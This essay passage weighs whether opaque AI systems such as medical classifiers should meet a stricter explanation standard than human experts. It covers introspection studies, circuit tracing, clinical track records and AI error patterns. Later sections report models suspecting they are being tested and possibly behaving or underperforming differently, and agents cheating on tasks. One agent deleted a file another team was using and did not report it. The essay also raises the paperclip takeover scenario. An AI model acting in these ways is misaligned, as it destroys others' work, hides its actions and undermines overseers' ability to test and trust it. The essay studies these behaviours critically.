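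*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model's report depends on its internal state at the time. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activity inside a model as it read a request to talk about a particular word, and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own output.

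Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may make up the details they add, such as how the thought "feels". The injections are also unlike anything that happens in normal use.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the first reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier state, which Johansson's participants mostly failed to do when they received the wrong photograph. But because Lindsey had altered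 that state, the check led the model to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified some of the components that produce such reports. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three models to name the place. On average, the models were right in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, whereas guessing among the places would be right in 10%. But the researchers had selected concepts that the models were good at locating, and one model wrongly reported a change in over a third of the trials without an injection.

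One small group of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which place it named. Zou and colleagues could suppress a report or make the model name a different place by altering these components. This helps to establish what caused a report more directly than any experiment on judges or shoppers could. But detecting a foreign pattern is a much simpler task than explaining a diagnosis. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models carry information about earlier injections, but it likewise does not infer that they have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves.

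### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer without asking the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the company doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. Its researchers have developed attribution graphs, which map some of the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers use a graph to identify internal features that may have mattered, then alter those features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announces tools that outsiders can use to do similar work on models whose weights are public.

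One result closely parallels the psychology of human explanation. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarizes the research, the model does mental arithmetic by running two calculations side by side, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for the exact last digit. To add 36 and 59, for instance, it might estimate a total in the nineties and separately work out that the total ends in 5. But when the model explains its method, it describes the procedure children learn at school.

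The school method is a good justification of the answer 95, and someone who only wanted to check the sum could use it. It wouldn't help an engineer work out what kind of sum the model would get wrong, because an error in the model's estimate could produce a mistake that nobody using the school method would make.

Attribution graphs also have serious limits. According to Knowledge Atlas, they capture only part of the computation, and a person needs hours to analyse the graph for one prompt. They also trace a substitute model, which may contain steps that the original lacks, so Rudin's objection to LIME applies to some design-level explanations too. The best answer to that objection is to run a follow-up experiment on the original model, because a step that exists only in the substitute should fail that test.

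### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Peters contrasted people, who tend to live up to the reasons they give, with AI systems in which one program decides and another explains. In a reasoning model, however, the same network writes the reasons and the answer. The reasons become part of the text from which it produces the answer, so they can influence the decision they explain.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies. In experiments that Young summarizes, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect differed considerably between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites another group that examined models' internal activity and found that the models sometimes settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning. In those cases the explanation is post hoc, even though it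 appears before the answer.

In one design, the model translates a question into computer code, which then calculates the answer. The code is therefore certain to explain the calculation faithfully, much as the visual characteristics explain the diagnosis in the two-step melanoma classifier. It doesn't explain how the model arrived at the code, and Young notes that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions.

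When the reasoning a model writes before answering does shape its answer, even the first applicant it rejects can learn at least some of the real grounds for the decision. This is an advantage over the human self-correction that Peters describes, which comes too late for the first applicant.

Peters's contrast is more convincing for later decisions. A language model normally starts a new case without the reasons it gave in the last one, unless someone supplies them. GPT-5.2's answers stated a principle of inaction but violated it when the sexes changed, an inconsistency that colleagues would criticize in a person. A bank could make its model more consistent by adding earlier reasons to the instructions or by training the model on them. But then the bank, rather than the model, would be keeping the commitment, and it would have to check that the model's decisions followed those reasons.

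### What greater access justifies

Researchers have run experiments on language models that nobody could run on a judge. They have given models random sets of preferences, injected concepts partway through a task, and replaced the activity in part of a network with activity recorded during a different run. They can also make as many copies of a network as they need, so a test on one copy leaves the others unchanged.

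This access supports the double standard argument's premise that human experts are at least as opaque as AI systems, because their brains are much harder to examine. But it also counts against premise 3, because it is a difference between people and machines that could justify asking more of machines. Regulators require flight recorders in airliners partly because recorders are practical and useful. Our inability to record pilots' thoughts in the same way would be a poor objection to that requirement.

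Zerilli and colleagues could reply that more information isn't always better, and that a patient has no use for an attribution graph. That is a good reason not to send the patient one, but it doesn't justify preventing researchers, regulators or the hospital from examining the system on the patient's behalf. A hospital that buys a classifier may be unable to examine it because the manufacturer keeps the weights. That part of the opacity comes from a commercial decision rather than the network's complexity.

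Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept limits to the argument from access. They describe the stricter standard as a default that people may set aside if it would prevent a powerful but opaque system from achieving a breakthrough. It would take engineers a great deal of work to trace every DERM result, and the explanations would still be partial. They could much more easily test whether the lighting or a ruler in the photograph changes the label. But tests can mislead. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a language model had recognized that it was being tested, and a model that does so may behave differently in ordinary use.

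Müller thinks that people who ask for explanations want some degree of justification rather than full transparency. In his view, the immediate aim is for the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and the system need not explain itself. The NHS would then have to justify discharging a patient after DERM labels a mole benign. It could cite the label, tests of what changes that label, and the proportion of cancers DERM misses. The patient could understand all of this without knowing what any weight in the network means.

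## Trust based on credentials and track records

A patient who can't follow a dermatologist's thinking, or DERM's, can still ask how often each is right. Few patients ask a doctor this. They rely on the doctor's licence and assume someone competent has checked. Critics of premise 1 cite licences and track records as evidence that trust in experts isn't blind. But such evidence justifies asking more of AI only if an AI system can't earn equally good credentials.

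### Accreditation and performance

Zerilli and colleagues want checks on a decision-maker to depend on the stakes, and they distinguish two kinds of audit. An accreditation-based audit checks whether the decision-maker has the right qualifications, which may be enough for a program that ranks web pages. When the stakes are high, they add a performance-based audit, which repeatedly checks whether the decision-maker does the work properly. Professionals must also keep up their training, and the equivalent for machines is a software upgrade.

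There is little evidence of how well an individual dermatologist performs. British doctors must renew their licence to practise every five years, based on regular appraisals, but they don't have to be tested on moles whose diagnoses are already known. Most moles that a dermatologist calls harmless are never biopsied. If one turns out to be cancer, the patient may see a different doctor, and the first may never hear of the mistake. There are at least published figures for how many cancers DERM catches.

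A track record also requires correct answers to compare the decisions with. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't. If a classifier labels a mole cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right. If a program picks someone as the best applicant for a job, nobody can confirm the choice, because a rejected applicant might have done better. Loan decisions are partly verifiable, because a bank learns which borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it turned down would have.

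As with hiring, nothing that happens later can prove that four years was the right sentence, so a judge can have credentials but no record of accuracy, and courts depend on published reasons instead. An AI system that recommended sentences would also lack a record of accuracy that could substitute for reasons. Robbins doubts that software for explaining opaque systems would supply the missing reasons, on much the same grounds that Rudin distrusts simple models of complicated ones. The argument that a good record makes explanations unnecessary is therefore much stronger for DERM than for an AI system that selects applicants or sentences defendants.

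### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. For half a century they have prescribed lithium to stabilize patients' moods, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that doctors should judge AI by its tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain it.

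London thinks people expect too much of medicine because they compare it with fields like structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, using a theory that covers nearly everything relevant. Medicine has no comparable theory of the body, so its explanations are often less reliable than its trial results. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. They could explain the operation clearly, but clinical trials showed the theory behind it was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

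London concludes that a general preference for simpler, less accurate systems puts patients at risk and, without proof of a compensating benefit, is "a lethal prejudice". The votes of the English citizens' juries suggest that many people agree when it comes to medicine.

London argues that hospitals should use an AI system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants more evidence than a high score. Researchers should compare the system with human doctors doing the same task, run trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking the system once hospitals are using it.

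A well-known case shows why the exact task matters. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as less likely to die. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have sent away patients in great danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's data could only show who would die after receiving the usual care, and that nobody should have expected the network to predict anything else.

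This is a fair defence of the network, but it also shows that an accuracy score can miss a danger. The network would have scored well in a test on past patients, because they had also received the usual care. To see the danger, someone had to notice how the network treated asthma, which is much easier with a readable model, and know enough medicine to find that odd.

The comparison with drugs has limits too. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't describe its mechanism but can give the patient a reason for prescribing it, such as the results of clinical trials. London's examples therefore count against demanding design-level explanations, but they do little to excuse a hospital that gives no reasons. Software also changes in a way that lithium doesn't. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers retrain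 some systems within months or even weeks, so a new version may arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. DERM doesn't change while in use, which avoids this problem until its maker releases an update.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). They accept that the opacity of drugs and human minds is a powerful objection to banning opaque AI altogether. But they deny that the more accurate system is always better for patients.

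A program's correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if doctors ignore it, and they may ignore a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Psychologists call this habit algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

Suppose doctors working alone make 20 mistakes in every 100 diagnoses. An opaque system catches 16 of them, but the doctors accept only half of its corrections, so 12 mistakes remain. A less accurate, interpretable system catches 12, and the doctors accept 10 of its corrections, so 10 mistakes remain. Patients do better with the less accurate system in this example, which ignores any bad advice from either one.

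Some doctors also want something other than accuracy from AI. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. One said the AI "doesn't have to be very accurate". Pathologists who use AI this way may care more about why it picked an area than how often it is right.

Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. They cite Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of neural networks, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

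They have less faith in adding explanations to an opaque system afterwards. If a program highlights part of a breast scan and rates the patient high-risk, a doctor who disagrees learns which area the program relied on but has little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues instead that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team and help doctors justify their decisions.

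Researchers could settle much of this with trials that give some doctors an opaque system and others an interpretable one, then compare their patients' health. If the patients whose doctors had the opaque system did better, algorithm aversion would be no reason to prefer the interpretable one. London also wants such trials, so the two sides are closer than the phrase "a lethal prejudice" suggests. Hatherley and colleagues reject only a blanket preference for accuracy, and they expect that opaque systems may eventually become safe enough to justify their use.

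Their main argument also assumes that a doctor stands between the system and the patient. When DERM classifies a mole as benign and the service discharges the patient, no dermatologist is there to ignore or misread the result. Yet *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against opaque AI compelling only when the system acts autonomously. The worry about an autonomous system must instead be that nobody will catch its mistakes. The seriousness of that worry depends on how many mistakes the system makes and how precisely a test can measure them.

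### How much a clean record proves

Imagine that a classifier has diagnosed 300 moles without a single mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it fails on any one case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

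p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A classifier that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a failure only about 5% of the time, and a worse one would do so even less often. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

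| Independent cases without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 100 | Below 3% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 500 | Below 0.6% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% |

One failure among the 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, whether a dermatologist or a classifier judged them.

But a track record only covers cases like those in the test. Suppose that 30 of the 300 moles were cancers and the classifier caught them all. With 95% confidence, that only shows that it misses fewer than 9.5% of cancers. If 12 of the 300 patients had black or brown skin, its failure rate for such patients could be as high as 22%. NHS England's advice that a clinician give a second reading for these patients makes sense if the tests included too few of them, even if DERM has made no known mistakes with them.

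The cases must also be independent. Ten photographs each of 30 moles provide much less evidence than one photograph each of 300 moles. Pictures used in training don't count, because the network may have memorized the answers. And if every photograph came from one clinic, the result may not hold at a clinic with different cameras.

### What an examination covers besides its questions

Medical examinations also test only a small sample of cases, but examiners treat the score as evidence of a wider ability. They can do this because they already know a lot about the candidates. Someone who can recognize a melanoma in a photograph can also tell when the photograph is blurred or shows a tattoo, and can admit to being unsure, so examiners don't need to test for these abilities.

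A licence also reflects a long period of practice under supervision. New doctors in Britain normally work for a year with provisional registration before they can register fully. Their supervisors see how they handle patients no examiner selected, including some who have two diseases at once or give inconsistent accounts of their symptoms.

A classifier's test score comes with none of this background. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler next to moles that worry them, a network may learn that rulers go with cancer. The network would then do well on test photographs from those dermatologists but badly at a clinic where nobody uses rulers. A simple classifier will also assign one of its mole labels to a photograph of a shoe, unless its developers have planned for such images.

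The same score can therefore support less confidence in a machine than in a person, so asking for more tests of the machine is not a double standard. In both cases, we need evidence that they can handle the cases they will meet. For doctors, much of this evidence already comes from their training and from the tendency of human errors to follow patterns that other people can anticipate. The developers of a classifier have to supply it by testing the classifier on blurred photographs, unusual cameras and rare diseases one by one.

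Examiners can also read too much into a human score. A doctor who passed twenty years ago may have forgotten a lot since, and a score earned after a night's sleep is weak evidence of how well the doctor makes decisions at the end of a long shift. The exam doesn't test whether the doctor takes some patients' pain less seriously than others'.

Developers can test a classifier on 100,000 photographs, more than any dermatologist would have time to examine, and the results apply to every identical copy. A trial of DERM is therefore evidence about the copy that will assess a particular patient's mole, if the patient's photographs are similar to those in the trial. The dermatologists' average score in the same trial is weaker evidence about the dermatologist the patient will see, who may be far better or worse than average.

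### A high score on simulated patients

In a recent test, an AI system diagnosed cases far more accurately than physicians, though the result leaves many questions unanswered. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, then debate and check one another's proposals before settling on an answer. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they would with a patient. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

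According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), there were 304 very hard cases, and physicians working without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% right. With that many cases, the margin of error for MAI-DxO's score is about four percentage points either way, so luck can't explain its lead.

The choice of physicians may partly explain why the panel of AI "doctors" did better. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were general practitioners and internists, whereas hospitals refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Outperforming a lone generalist is weak evidence that the AI panel would outperform a panel of human specialists. The result still matters for patients who can't get to a specialist, since a generalist may be their only alternative.

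The cases are also unusual. Medical journals choose cases that will teach their readers something, so rare diseases are far more common in them than among typical patients. A doctor who suspected a rare disease in every patient would do better on such cases than in ordinary practice, where most headaches are not signs of a rare disease. MAI-DxO also led on the emergency cases, though by a smaller margin, which partly addresses this concern.

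The scores also don't settle Hatherley and colleagues' question about benefit. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, may forget a symptom, refuse a test or misunderstand a question. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* consider current tests inadequate for judging such systems. They want standard tests that reflect the complexity of real medicine before hospitals use the systems.

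Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A score of 83% is a strong reason to run that study, much as a good exam result is a reason to let a graduate start work under supervision.

### Supervised practice for a machine

Utah has begun to supervise an AI system in roughly this way. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

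Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong at any stage. After 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the system makes mistakes in fewer than 3% of cases, and after 500, in fewer than 0.6%. This would be reasonable evidence for a mild treatment, but it wouldn't rule out rare harms. If one patient in a thousand had a dangerous reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reaction in the first 500.

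The pilot therefore relies on more than the count of clean cases. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should do little damage. The physicians' approval is reliable only if they check each prescription carefully, and a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not look hard at the next one.

The comparison with a trainee stops holding when a mistake has to be corrected. A trainee can learn from a mistake and still be the person the supervisor knows. If Nolla Health corrects a mistake by retraining its system, the earlier cases are a record of the old version. The state would then have to decide whether the new version can keep that record or should start again with its first patient. Requiring a new record after every small repair would discourage repairs, but without any such requirement a company could keep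 its credentials for a system it had replaced.

### Systems that suspect a test

Calculations like these assume that a system behaves the same in a test as in use, which language models have made less certain. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on safety tests of a model from Anthropic. Its output more often expressed suspicion of being tested than that of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its own tests of a pre-release version, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

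If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing 300 tests that it suspected shows only how it behaves under suspicion. Running another 3,000 wouldn't help if the model recognized those too. Suspicion alone doesn't prove that the model behaves differently outside tests, but it removes a reason for assuming that it behaves the same.

People also know when they are being tested, and drivers are more careful with an examiner in the car. Institutions therefore look at ordinary work as well. A hospital can review a doctor's past cases, which the doctor handled without expecting anyone to check them. It can also review an AI system's records, although by then the system has already affected patients.

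The problem is also more serious for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model that suspects it is being tested could easily refrain from breaking a rule, but its suspicion won't help it diagnose a disease it doesn't recognize. It could still do worse on a test of ability on purpose. A skin classifier that receives only a photograph has no conversation or instructions from which to infer that it is being tested.

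Explanations can help here even if tested performance is what ultimately matters. Researchers learned of the model's suspicion because the model expressed it. If they had recorded only whether the model broke the rules, they would have had a good score and no reason to doubt that score. Similarly, an engineer who found that a skin classifier relied on rulers would know that its score won't hold everywhere. London's case for tested accuracy therefore also supports inspecting AI systems, at least by the people who design and interpret the tests.

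### A stricter standard for better AI

Zerilli and colleagues would hold AI and people to the same standard, with one exception for AI that becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They ask why anyone would use machines that decide no better than people, apart from gains in efficiency. Rules could therefore aim to bring out the best in AI, even if no human could meet them. Governments similarly require safety equipment in new cars but don't make the owners of vintage cars install it.

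This is a good reason to demand more accuracy and fairness from AI, but a weaker reason to demand more explanation. Suppose doctors miss 10 cancers in every 100, an opaque system misses 2, and the best explainable system misses 6. A rule that allowed only explainable systems would lead to 4 more missed cancers in every 100 than using the opaque system. The more accurate the opaque system is, the larger this difference becomes. If Rudin is right that explainable systems are often just as accurate, the rule may lead to no extra missed cancers, but then it would be reasonable whether or not AI was better than people.

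Even a demand for more accuracy can harm patients. If regulators required MAI-DxO to reach 95% on very hard cases before any hospital could use it, patients would in the meantime depend on physicians who get 36% right. It would make more sense to allow a system that had proved better than the available doctors, then require its maker to keep improving it and publish its errors.

DERM is no more accurate than dermatologists, so it is far from qualifying for the exception. MAI-DxO comes much closer on accuracy, at least when compared with generalists on simulated patients. But Zerilli and colleagues also require AI to be less discriminatory, and overall accuracy can't establish that, because it can be high even when results are poor for a small group of patients.

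The exception also limits premise 3, because under it a large difference in quality is a reason to ask more of AI. This is awkward for defenders of opaque AI, since the case for using it is strongest when it is much better than people, which is also when they would allow stricter rules. They can avoid this problem if the stricter rules apply to results. A hospital could then require MAI-DxO to make fewer errors than any physician without requiring a fuller explanation than a physician gives.

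## Shared human cognition and the predictability of errors

Zerilli and colleagues would allow a stricter standard for AI that became much better than people, while Hill defends one because AI is stranger than people. He accepts that an opaque AI system can be as transparent as a human expert, and that either may give plausible reasons that have little to do with how it decided. But he thinks equal transparency isn't enough if what is hidden in one is more dangerous than what is hidden in the other.

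### Hill's objection

Hill's extreme case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who fear that AI could threaten human survival. A very powerful AI system instructed to make paper clips might find that the best way to follow its instructions is to turn the whole universe into paper clips. No human manager would do this, however little anyone knows about how managers' minds work. Hill allows that the fear may be mistaken, but showing that AI is as transparent as people doesn't answer it. The system could give sensible reasons for each step while heading for disaster, and those reasons would make the danger harder to notice.

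Zerilli and colleagues quote Muehlhauser's admission that the human brain is largely a black box. For example, someone who sees a bat swinging at their eyes will often duck, although scientists barely understand how the brain produces the movement. Hill draws the opposite lesson from this example, arguing that the process, though hidden, is stable, much the same in everyone, and won't destroy humanity.

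Hill's second case is discrimination. He expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may create new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them. Zerilli and colleagues had responded to worries about biased machines by pointing out that people are biased too. Hill thinks this is a good reply to the worry that AI copies human prejudice, but not to the worry that AI will add to it.

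Zerilli and colleagues provide a possible example of such an addition. A face recognition system trained mostly on white faces might reject the passport photos of Asian applicants because it classifies their eyes as closed. A prejudiced clerk could treat the same applicants badly in many ways but would be unlikely to make that mistake. Hill's own evidence is weaker. He quotes two philosophers who trace a distinctive problem with algorithms to impossibility theorems, which show that a decision rule generally can't satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once. But Zerilli and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to human decision-makers.

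Hill also considers whether he is prejudiced against machines. He imagines new kinds of humans who evolve as fast as AI, in equally varied environments and with equally varied starting instructions, and who might be just as indifferent to human concerns. He says we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it had changed slowly and become as predictable as people over a long period of observation, there might be no relevant difference between it and people. Hill's standard therefore depends on how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker's hidden processes are, not on whether the decision-maker is human. If AI does worse on these measures, premise 3 is false.

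The thought experiment clears Hill of prejudice, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system resembles the imagined humans. DERM doesn't update itself in use, and it can only choose among seven labels, so it can't pursue a goal by bizarre means. The paper clip case is more relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing their own series of actions. Hill's three properties also don't always occur together, since a prejudice that everyone shares is stable and uniform but not safe.

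### Predicting people by simulating them

Because people share the same kind of cognition, they can predict each other's mental processes without seeing them. A nurse who wonders whether a surgeon will miscount the instruments after a long operation can imagine doing the count after ten hours of standing. The nurse is using their own mind as a model of the surgeon's, which psychologists call simulation. Simulation requires no knowledge of neuroscience, but it works only if the two minds are alike in the relevant ways.

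Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe why human errors are easy to anticipate. People tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and is also likely to admit not knowing calculus. Tired and distracted people make more mistakes. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are scattered across subjects, so that a model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and that models are just as confident when they are wrong.

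They also mention some ways language models resemble people. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers to opinion polls. And language models, perhaps like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested how well people can predict AI by consulting their own minds. They gave 300 Americans nine economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to gamble or to give to a stranger. Participants made their own choices, then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o when it acted for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o had. Individual participants also tended to predict that the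 AI would choose as they had.

Another 300 participants predicted other people's choices. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. This is good evidence for the idea behind Hill's objection, since projection works better when the other mind is human. He and colleagues found no sign that experienced AI users predicted GPT-4o any better.

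The experiment was about preferences, and misjudging generosity is different from misjudging where a system will fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied failures using 19,000 examples of how people generalize from an answer they have seen to other tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models would succeed.

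One such expectation is that someone who is good at one task will usually be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect this of AI even after seeing evidence against it. In the experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people treated an AI system's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the system was bad in general. This inference makes sense for an accountant who can't add, but an AI system may fail at something simple and still be good at something hard.

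People don't always reason this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 participants could use an AI system that made diagrams with planted errors. They used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This may keep people from giving up on a useful system too soon, but it doesn't help them predict which diagram the system will get wrong next.

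### Errors that other people don't anticipate

Imagining oneself in an expert's place is a less reliable way to predict their errors when training has changed how they think. A patient can imagine being a dermatologist who is tired or in a hurry, but not how a mole looks to someone who has examined thousands. The patient may therefore foresee that the dermatologist will do worse late in the day, but not which moles will be misleading, though another dermatologist might. Patients are protected mostly by the ability of colleagues to anticipate one another's mistakes, and engineers who have tested a classifier for years could acquire a similar ability.

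People also can't detect an error by simulating someone else's reasoning if they would make the same error themselves. The breast cancer surgeons who relied on a false theory for decades could predict one another's decisions very well, but their agreement made the mistake look like good practice.

Even people whose job is to predict others can be wrong about the same person. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares jury consultants with two machine-learning models that predicted the leanings of the same jurors. In a substantial number of cases, both models were right and most of the consultants were wrong, while the opposite was comparatively rare.

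People may also be unaware of their own prejudices. Zerilli and colleagues argue that racial prejudice is often tied to fear and changes how a person processes information, so evidence against the prejudice may have little effect. They think bias in AI comes mostly from its data and is easier to correct.

Hill claims only that human errors are safer than those of AI, not that they are harmless. But he supports this mainly with an example in which the AI destroys everything. In ordinary decisions, human errors could seem safer than they are because they are familiar. For example, a bank may know exactly how its loan officers are prejudiced and do nothing about it.

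### Humans and AI on the same cases

The best way to find out whether AI errors differ from human ones is to give both the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems, and records that raters checked for deception or unsafe actions by an AI system. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The table shows how often they were right on the same items.

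| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human group right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Human group wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If Sonnet's errors and the human group's errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347). Both were wrong on 22%, so many of the same items were hard for both. But the human group was right on more than a third of the items that Sonnet got wrong.

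Shi and colleagues chose items that were hard for AI, so these figures don't show how often people or AI are wrong in ordinary use. The raters were online workers, and trained professionals might have made different mistakes.

AI systems sometimes make errors that people would hardly ever make. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) calls these "non-human" errors and gives the example of a system that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat. It also describes image-recognition research in which people's errors were typically caused by things like poor lighting or an awkward angle, whereas models were more likely to identify two different people as the same person. A security guard knows to look twice at a dark photograph, but would have no similar reason to double-check a model's identification from a clear one.

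The difference also affects how easy the errors are to correct. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) describes a project that used language models to produce library records. Human errors in such work are often systematic. If a cataloguer always puts the date in the wrong field, a colleague who notices can correct every record in the same way. The models' errors varied from one record to the next, which made them harder for both people and programs to find and correct.

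AI errors do come with some warning signs. Shi and colleagues measured whether models' stated confidence was a guide to their accuracy. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time and Google's Gemini about 68%, where chance would give 50%. Stated confidence is far from a reliable "I don't know", but it is a better guide than Schneier and Sanders's description of language models suggests.

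### How much AI systems differ from one another

Hill holds that AI is diverse, and tests of conduct support him. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages results across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

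OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company also differed widely. One of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 18.6%. A firm that had come to trust one Google agent would therefore have little basis for trusting another.

The range depends partly on which models and tasks the testers choose. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. But *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that when AISI gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the rates ranged only from 7.8% to 14.1%. Neither test had human participants. People also differ greatly in honesty. For example, some employees cheat on their expenses whenever they can, while others never do. To show that AI agents vary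 more than people, someone would have to give people the same tasks.

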